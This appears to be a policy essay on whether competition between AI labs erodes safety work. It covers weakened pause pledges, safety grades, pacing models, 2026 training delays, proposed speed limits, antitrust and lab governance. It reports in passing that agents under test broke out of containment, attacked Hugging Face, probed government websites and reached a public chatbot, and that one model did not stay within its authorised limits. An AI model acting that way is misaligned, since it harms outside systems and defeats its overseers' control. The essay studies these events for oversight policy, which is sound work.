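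A promise to keep safeguards unless a rival loosens its own can be reasonable. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make a biological weapon, holding back a similar model protects the public much less than it would have before that release. But every company can make its promise conditional in the same way. Once one laboratory loosens its safeguards, a second may loosen its own in response, and a third may then follow them.

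### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic removed that pledge on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the danger to the public depends on the whole industry. It says that if one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

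The founders started Anthropic on nearly that same argument, which the company now uses to justify a weaker promise. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for, so it was reacting to a race it expected rather than to any one rival's release.

The clearest link between competition and a change in safety policy is at Anthropic, because the company itself cited competition as a reason. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

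But Anthropic dropped only a promise about the future, not any test or safeguard. GovAI, a research group whose initial reaction to the new policy was rather negative, stresses in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the dangers of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to have outsiders review it.

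Anthropic now promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In the second situation, Anthropic would delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

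The first promise takes effect only if there is clear evidence of a lead, but Anthropic can drop it as soon as it no longer believes the lead is significant. Leads are hard to measure from outside, as the surprise over Google's November models showed, so a cautious reading of the evidence would usually leave Anthropic free to continue.

The second promise fails if a single close competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic has four such competitors, and each has an 80% chance of meeting the standard, independently of the others. The chance that all four meet it is only 41%. (The percentages are invented, but the chance always falls as competitors are added, unless they are certain to comply.)

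Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic worried most about this kind of race, and Anthropic has promised least about it. Anthropic also promises to adopt a rival's better precautions if they would be no more burdensome for Anthropic than for the rival, but it does not promise to delay a model while it does so.

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times since February. The July version (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. This does not commit Anthropic to pausing, though it does sometimes hold back voluntarily. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

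The promises to delay also apply only to models above a high threshold. In the July version, a model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also qualifies if AI progress reaches double its previous fastest sustained rate, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic made clear that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI's help. A model that would be very dangerous in the hands of hackers could still fall below this threshold.

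The policy also addresses marginal risk, the danger that a company adds to what its rivals are already causing. If five laboratories had models that were equally useful for a cyberattack, each could truthfully say that withholding its own would make little difference, because criminals could use one of the other four. If all five released their models for that reason, criminals could use any of them. Anthropic has promised to admit when its models are dangerous in absolute terms, even if their marginal risk is small. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve any decision that depends heavily on marginal risk.

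Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He acknowledges that many readers took the policy as a binding promise. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some no longer trust any laboratory's safety commitments.

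Karnofsky is right about what the original pledge said, but his defence makes the pledge look less valuable. A promise to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and it has the most to lose when its rivals are carrying on. If Anthropic was always free to withdraw the pledge when rivals carried on, the pledge never protected the public much against a race.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them by making the pledges depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

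### What is known about safety spending

Cuts to testing are harder to judge because the companies publish few useful figures on how much they put into safety. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to 16. That figure covers only one kind of safety work at one company. It excludes staff who test models before release or prevent misuse, and OpenAI may have hired many of them in the meantime.

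Anthropic's finances are now public, but they contain little information about safety spending. The Indian Express reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. That total does not separate safety research from training new models and serving customers. If 1% went to safety, that would be about $90 million; if 10% did, it would be almost $900 million. Anthropic would have had to nearly quadruple its spending on safety computing in a year just to keep that share constant. A company growing this fast can therefore truthfully announce a large increase in safety spending while the share is falling.

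Accountants would have trouble separating safety work from product work, because some safety work also improves the product, and two companies could classify the same researcher differently.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. The prospectus therefore links competition to speed, but it is weak evidence of what executives believe. A prospectus is written partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so lawyers include every threat they can think of, and investors do not want to read that their money will pay for delays.

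Shareholders will have limited power to make Anthropic hurry. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of the directors. If Anthropic cuts its safety work to please investors, its leaders will have chosen to do so. They may still feel pressure from investors, since Anthropic needs money for computing and pays its staff partly in shares.

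### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes the broadest comparison of the laboratories' safety work. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, protects whistleblowers and lets outsiders examine its models. Five of the nine companies also answered a survey. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in six areas, and the Institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

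| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
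| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Existential safety covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Customers have less reason to demand good work here than in any other area, and every company gets a poor grade. These grades fit the argument that competition rewards the kinds of safety people can see. A simpler explanation is that nobody yet knows how to control such systems, so even a company with no rivals might do badly.

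The Index is better at measuring what companies disclose than what they do. Ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information, and one of those is whether a company answered the Institute's survey. xAI did not, so its F grade may partly reflect how little it disclosed, though a company with a strong safety team would have good reason to disclose that.

The Institute is also a campaigner. It published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and it gives companies credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. In its summary of the Index, it says it wants to create "reputational pressure" to offset the rewards for putting profit ahead of safety. Musk was one of its early supporters, but it still gave his company a failing grade, so past ties do not seem to have led to lenient grading.

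### Other explanations

The companies' safety grades range from C+ to F, even though they sell to many of the same customers and hire from the same small group of researchers. Competition can't explain all of that difference, so part of it must come from the companies' leaders and from the law. The Future of Life Institute attributes the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation. Leaders who think the danger is small will spend little on safety even without a rival, and the institute reports that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

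Competition could still explain some of the differences in the companies' grades if it puts the most pressure on those that are behind. The experiment with human players gave only tentative support to that idea. The three companies with the best grades have also been near the front for years. This may be because companies with a lead find it easier to be cautious, or only because rich companies can hire more people to write safety reports.

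Comparing one company with itself over time avoids some of these problems. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, but by 2025 some testers had only days to test new models. Altman was in charge both times, so his preferences alone are a poor explanation unless they changed. OpenAI clearly had more strong rivals by 2025. It was also releasing models more often, with smaller differences between them, and had more automated tests, so some reduction in testing time would have been reasonable. But the Financial Times' sources thought the cuts went further than that.

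Companies can resist commercial pressure when their leaders care enough. The Future of Life Institute, which is otherwise critical of Anthropic's military work, records that the company gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The decision is only a partial guide to what Anthropic would do in a race, where a long pause in training could make it lose its place at the frontier rather than a single customer.

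The incidents of 2026, in which models under test broke into outside systems, also do not show whether competitive pressure has affected safety work. The laboratories' published accounts mostly describe how the agents behaved and how the tests failed to contain them, and do not establish that haste was the cause. Engineers might have isolated a test badly because they were rushing to meet a launch date, or because they underestimated what the model could do, despite having plenty of time. To find out which, investigators would need to see the original schedule and ask whether anyone had requested more time and who had refused it.

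## Whether rivals can slow down together

A laboratory that gives its testers more time than its rivals do may lose its place at the frontier, so several of the companies' leaders now argue that all the laboratories should slow down at the same time. They use the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing capability work so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or delayed some of their work in 2026, but each acted alone.

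### When selfish rivals would slow down

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies that care only about profit may slow down if the annual risk of disaster is high enough. The model also shows when one company would slow down even if the other did not.

Slowing from full speed to the speed of safety research, a fraction g of full speed, costs a company profit growth of (1 − g) × α, where α is the rate at which its own progress raises its profits. If its rival slows down as well, the company gets back (1 − g) × β, because the rival's progress was lowering its profits at rate β. Slowing down together therefore costs less than slowing down alone, which produces two thresholds:

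| Annual risk of disaster | What the companies can settle into | Example |
|---|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 2% |
| λ between the two thresholds | Racing or pacing | 2% to 5% |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 5% |

(The example assumes that safety research moves at half speed, that α is 10% a year and that β is 6%. These figures are invented.)

For the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a company with a small lead over its rival. If the rival is determined to race, the leader's expected profits are about 1.5% lower if it slows down until the rival catches up than if it races from the start. If the rival would also slow down once the two were level, the leader would gain by waiting. Letters, speeches and agreements can make a difference in this range because they may change what each company expects of the other.

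Only the leading company can reduce the danger on its own, because the danger depends on the most capable model. But it has to slow down early enough. If capability is already far ahead of safety research, the leader would have to wait so long for the research to catch up, and give up so much growth, that it is better off continuing to race. Faster safety research makes it more attractive for companies to match its speed, because they give up less growth by doing so.

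Real laboratories may find restraint harder than these two companies do, because at least four of them compete at the frontier and their leaders disagree about the danger.

### Why hidden models make restraint harder

Companies usually finish a model months before the public sees it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that each company learns about its rival's progress only after a delay. Both go slowly as long as each believes the other is doing the same, but if one discovers that the other has cheated, it races from then on.

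The threat to race in response is weaker when a company's racing takes longer to discover. If companies advance at half speed while doing safety research, one that secretly races for six months can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival responds. The rival can then race too, but it won't close the gap.

An agreement can survive more secrecy when the danger is greater. With the invented figures above and a 10% discount rate, the formula allows pacing to last at an annual risk of 3% even if companies can hide their progress for almost five years. At a risk of 2.1%, pacing fails if they can hide it for more than five months. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the risk is only just high enough for companies to cooperate. Pacing fails below the lower risk threshold even with complete openness, while above the upper threshold it can last however long companies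 can hide their progress.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal models, because rivals would then learn of cheating sooner. But they assume that a model creates no risk until its developer deploys it, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a counterexample. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 95% of the roughly 1,200 agents in that test ran on an internal OpenAI research model. Evaluators may therefore be even more useful than Fudenberg and Koh's analysis implies, because a secret model can cause an accident as well as help its developer win the race.

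### What the companies held back in 2026

| Announced or reported | Company | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | No fixed date | Its skill at finding weaknesses in software |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second | Safety after the Hugging Face attack |
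| Late September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards | Safety and security work |
| 28 September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | It did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Better security and alignment |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse | Misuse |

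Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes how Anthropic gave Mythos first to selected companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so that they could prepare defences before hackers had anything similar. That may have protected the public, but delaying a model's release is different from slowing development, because a company can still use a model it keeps from its customers to build the next one.

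OpenAI's August pauses affected training itself. Axios reported the two-week pause, and OpenAI gave the restart date for the large run in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The September pause was broader. OpenAI wrote in its 30 November post, *People must remain in control of the future*, that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cites TechCrunch's account of the incidents that led to it, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites.

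Both OpenAI pauses followed accidents. They are good evidence that a company will stop when its own systems have alarmed it, but weaker evidence that it will give up a lead as a precaution. Days after the September pause, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost weeks but kept its position among its rivals.

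Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January and may extend the delay. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Dozens of technical staff moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are due to follow, including leaders of capability work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The transfers matter more than the date, because a company can start training later without doing any more safety work.

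Competitors kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, 9to5Mac reported in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the month Amodei announced the pause in general releases.

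In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that is behind races until it catches up, even when both companies are pacing, so Google's releases alone don't show that pacing has failed. A better test is whether a company slows down once it is level or ahead. Google faced that choice in November, when its models returned to the top of the industry's rankings, and Kavukcuoglu called being at the frontier "priority zero". That suggests Google was still racing, though a few weeks of releases reflect decisions its managers made months earlier.

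### How much six weeks is worth

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That gap is a fair measure of what Anthropic is risking, but the delay should also be compared with the speed of the work.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an estimate of that speed in November. Anthropic had invited METR's researchers to examine internal data and interview staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. They believed much of the increase came from the help of AI.

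If the estimate is right, a company that worked at the new pace for 46 weeks and stopped for the other six would still make about 77% more progress in a year than it did at the old pace. Anthropic's delay slows progress less than a full stop would, because its staff can keep doing other capability research while they wait to start pretraining. The delay may give safety teams useful time, but it doesn't slow the company to its 2025 pace.

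METR's estimate covers only one company and only tasks that somebody can specify clearly. Progress may be slower on work that requires judgment about what to do. However, METR had unusually good access to the company, and the finding was unflattering to it, since its chief executive had called for slower progress two months earlier.

### Who would enforce a slowdown

| Proposal | What it would slow | Who would enforce it |
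|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, 28 July | Nothing yet; it seeks the tools for a future slowdown | Nobody yet |
| Amodei's first essay, 12 September | The rate of unchecked AI progress | Evaluators would check; companies and governments would agree the limits |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Nothing | Nobody outside the companies |
| Amodei's second essay, 30 November | The use of new models to build their successors, and training beyond set thresholds | Government agencies, with power to block a model |
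| Altman and Brockman's post, 30 November | Progress beyond capability thresholds | Not stated |

More than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories had signed the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, when Fortune (2026) reported on it. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. According to The AI Daily Brief's summary, they argued that competitive pressure stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and political ways of slowing down in case that became necessary, but they did not request a slowdown.

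Six weeks later Amodei wrote that the industry should slow down now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two for alignment work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

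Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then the laboratories in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and finally governments would try to bring in China. The evaluators came first because a company can't rely on a promise that nobody can check. Hassabis's proposed standards body, published in July, would have tested models and could have coordinated a slowdown.

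In November Amodei moved from agreements to legislation, writing that self-regulation was not enough because one company that refused to comply could endanger the public. Under his outline, frontier companies would have to assess the risks of a model when they began to train it or use it internally, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. The law would set a minimum, and American states could demand more.

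### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop its successors. An agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt. Amodei compares the proposal to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*).

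A company can continue its research during the wait by using its older model. Suppose the new model would make research twice as fast. In a 75-day wait, researchers do work that would have taken about 37 days with the new model, so they lose about 38 days. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, they lose about 68 days. The rule therefore delays research very little when AI speeds it up only slightly, and much more when AI speeds it up greatly, which is when self-improvement is most dangerous.

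The wait also limits how many times a year a new generation of models can help build the next. A 90-day wait allows about four such steps a year and a 60-day wait about six, even if training takes no time. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would allow 26. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this wait as experimental. It applies after Anthropic trains any model that "advances the frontier". With today's training times, 14 days will barely slow the company, though it may learn how to run such a rule.

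An agency would still have to decide which research counts as safety work. Teaching a model to follow long instructions reliably makes it easier to control, but also better at research. If companies decide for themselves, the exemption could cover much of what the rule is meant to delay.

Amodei also wants the law to stop a company from training or deploying a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safeguards have improved to match. Diario TI reports that he suggested an agency such as CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, should set the thresholds, and that he did not propose any himself. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei had explained how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. That is a reason to limit what an agency may do and let courts review its decisions. It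 is a weaker argument against the law itself, because without the law company executives would make the same decisions.

Congress would also have to pass such a law. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which may help, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, but President Trump could veto the bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that in September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

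Some of Amodei's critics think his proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. A ban would be easier to explain than a set of thresholds, but officials would still need a way to tell when a model was close to superintelligence.

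### Altman and Brockman's limits

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. They argued in OpenAI's post that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

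OpenAI's leaders go further than Amodei in one respect. His rules would let capability rise for as long as safety kept up, whereas they say that society should also decide how far superintelligence may go. But they don't say who would set the limits, test the models or punish a company that exceeded them. They describe shared standards as a way to keep careful companies from losing out to careless ones, but voluntary standards can't do that if the careless companies ignore them.

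Their main measure would be perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text, so a lower score is better. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations.

Perplexity takes little computation to measure and improves fairly steadily as models grow, but laboratories would have trouble comparing their scores because the result depends on the test text and on how a model divides words into pieces. If a model splits a long word into four pieces, three of them may be easy to predict, which can give it a better average score than a model that predicts the whole word at once. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki acknowledged the difficulty of comparing laboratories, and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay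 within a perplexity limit while making its model much more capable in other ways. OpenAI wants to use other tests as well. It published its own scores over time as a first step, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from its internal code.

### What the White House Accord binds

The White House Accord, which calls for internal controls and outside audits, is the only one of these texts that the companies have signed together. *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter article from AI Central, says the 308-word document uses "should" throughout but sets no deadlines, names no auditors and includes no penalties.

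The Accord is not legally enforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". An agency might still use ordinary consumer law to act against a signatory that misled its customers about its safety controls.

AI Central argues that every signatory already did most of what the Accord asks for. If so, the Accord changed little when it was signed, though it may make it harder for a company to drop a practice later. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify" the measures over time. A law based on the Accord would make audits compulsory, but it would need a separate rule on pace to slow companies down.

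### Agreements between rivals and competition law

Competitors that agree to delay training a model may be breaking the law, even though each may decide to delay on its own. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see such an agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation.

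Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification. They judge others by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Lawfare has published a proposal for the government to confirm that it will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Even then, the companies would have to persuade a court that slower progress benefited customers.

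Lawyers disagree about whether antitrust law would allow the laboratories to agree to slow down. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge told Clubic, in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, that the laboratories had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. Competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He thought that if the companies had agreed on safety tests instead, any delay to releases would have been only a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, and that the law protects them as restrictions necessary to a legitimate collaboration.

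A European case shows that regulators will punish an agreement between competitors even when its subject is worthy. Car makers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, Clubic reports. The car makers had agreed to withhold an improvement that protected the public, whereas AI companies would be delaying a product they consider dangerous. Still, the case suggests that a safety agreement carries the most legal risk when it also limits how much safety each company provides.

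Companies have little official guidance on whether they may slow down together. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* recounts that in December 2024 the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The government began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026 and had not issued one by July. A 2014 policy statement encourages companies to share technical information about cyberattacks but, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains, does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A company that wants more certainty can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it.

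Amodei wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. His suspicion is a version of the charge that calling for caution protects incumbents.

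OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, from Asianet Newsable, notes that the talks seemed to be about cooperation on safety, not an agreement to slow down. Lehane and Amodei could therefore both be right, since sharing a warning about a dangerous fault is legally much safer than agreeing when to train the next model. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data, but it would not cover an agreement on the pace of development.

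Four subscribers to AI services have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, alleging that the companies agreed to slow development and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable. According to Tom's Hardware, the plaintiffs accept that AI should slow down for safety but object to private companies arranging it among themselves. To win, they would have to show that the companies made an agreement, and the fact that several executives praised the same essay is weak evidence of one.

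A law would largely solve this problem. If Congress required a 60-day wait, companies that waited would be obeying the law and would not need a deal with their rivals. Until then, each company has to decide on its own whether to slow down. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. If its rivals take the same position, no company has to slow down before the others.

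### Why outsiders may doubt a private delay

Outsiders cannot easily confirm that Anthropic would have begun pretraining in November. A company might say it delayed for safety when the cause was late chips or a failed experiment. Its internal schedule would help outsiders tell the difference, as it would help them tell whether a test was rushed.

Punto Informatico reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's since mid-October, so these independent researchers could see that schedule if their access is full enough. Written reports may be less reliable. Mowshowitz suspects that companies could manipulate compulsory risk reports without much difficulty, because Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy Californian law and keeps a separate policy for its real decisions.

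Evaluators at one company also can't reassure its rivals unless they are allowed to share their findings with those rivals. A report that Anthropic has kept its promise would be enough, and it would not need to reveal how Anthropic's next model works. For pacing to hold, Google and xAI would have to let in evaluators who are just as free to share what they find.

Sceptics suspect a commercial motive. Scientific American observed that Anthropic's earlier call for a possible pause came days after it confidentially filed to sell shares, and two months after it declared Mythos too dangerous to release. Announcing that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it. Bergmayer offered a different commercial explanation, that companies may be cautious before a share sale because they are unsure how the markets will react.

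The November delay fits these theories less well, because Anthropic had already raised its money. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei published his essay eleven days later. The shares then rose 15.9% in a day to close at $106.45, according to the Associated Press. So the company did not obviously lose its investors' support by showing restraint.

The one-day rise is poor evidence that investors rewarded the delay. The shares had been volatile since the sale and had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before, so some of the rise may have been a recovery. On the same day, Reuters reported that Anthropic was preparing an announcement about encryption that could withstand quantum computers, after days of speculation that it had found a serious weakness in existing methods. Infobae's *Debemos garantizar que las personas sigan teniendo el control* (2026) mentions that report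 but does not connect it with the shares. Investors may also have thought that the delay would avoid an expensive accident, or that a model needing so much care must be very good.

### Whether China would follow

Anthropic has concluded that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree, as CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* notes. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most. If Chinese companies kept working at the same speed, a six-week delay across the American industry would use up 12% to 23% of that lead. The United States would still be ahead after one such delay, but a series of them would soon remove the lead.

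Amodei wants to protect American companies' lead by restricting chip exports to China and its remote use of data centres abroad. If these measures slow Chinese developers, American companies can slow down too without losing ground. But the measures also make an agreement with China harder to reach, because China would have to accept limits from a country that is trying to keep it behind. Tom's Hardware reports that China Daily, a state newspaper, compared his proposal to a "club" that had drafted its rules before announcing the guest list.

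In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. It could help them avoid misunderstanding an accident, but it commits neither side to slowing down. The recent safety measures by Chinese companies suggest they might take part in a wider arrangement, though testing a model is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying one.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, China's efforts to catch up don't prove that it would keep racing once it drew level. But the United States would need some way to find out whether China was still racing, and evaluators inside an American laboratory such as Anthropic can't see what a laboratory in Hangzhou is training.

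## Whether more laboratories spread control or concentrate it

A law that slowed every laboratory equally would leave the same people in charge. OpenAI's founders thought a second laboratory would protect the world from a single controller of AI, but people who worry about concentrated power in AI may mean any of three things.

An industry is concentrated if only a few companies can train a frontier model. Control of a company is concentrated if one person or a small group can outvote everyone else. An actor has decisive power if nobody else could resist it, even by joining forces. These need not occur together. A public water company is a monopoly, but voters can replace the people who run it, and it can't take over the country. Five laboratories, each controlled by one person, would be a less concentrated industry than a monopoly, but those five people would still have enormous power.

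A new laboratory makes the industry less concentrated almost by definition, but it does not change who controls the existing laboratories. The dispute is mostly about whether adding a laboratory makes it less likely that anyone will gain decisive power.

### Who can overrule whom

| Laboratory | Who chooses most of the directors | Who could override that |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | No shareholder |
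| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, though one of its four seats needs the consent of a board committee | All seven founders together with a majority of voting shareholders |
| xAI, within SpaceX | Elon Musk | Nobody without his votes |
| Google DeepMind, within Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | Other shareholders, if Page or Brin joins them |

The OpenAI Foundation is OpenAI's original nonprofit under a new name. In the October 2025 restructuring, before later funding rounds, it received about 26% of the business and Microsoft received about 27%. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors whatever the size of its stake. Microsoft cannot, so its influence comes from its money, its computing power and its licence to use OpenAI's technology.

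The Foundation may not be very independent of the company it controls. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all its directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. One exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release. In 2026 OpenAI added the chief executives of two banks to its board as it prepared to sell shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. Their financial expertise is useful for a listing but not for deciding whether a model is safe.

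Anthropic's arrangement is the most complicated. The seven founders own about 10% of the company (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), but a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of them can outvote all other shareholders combined. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, and the share lapses once there have been fewer than three founders left for 90 days (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

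The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep the founders in check. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports that it can name four of the seven directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* adds an important qualification: the trust picks three by itself, but the fourth also needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

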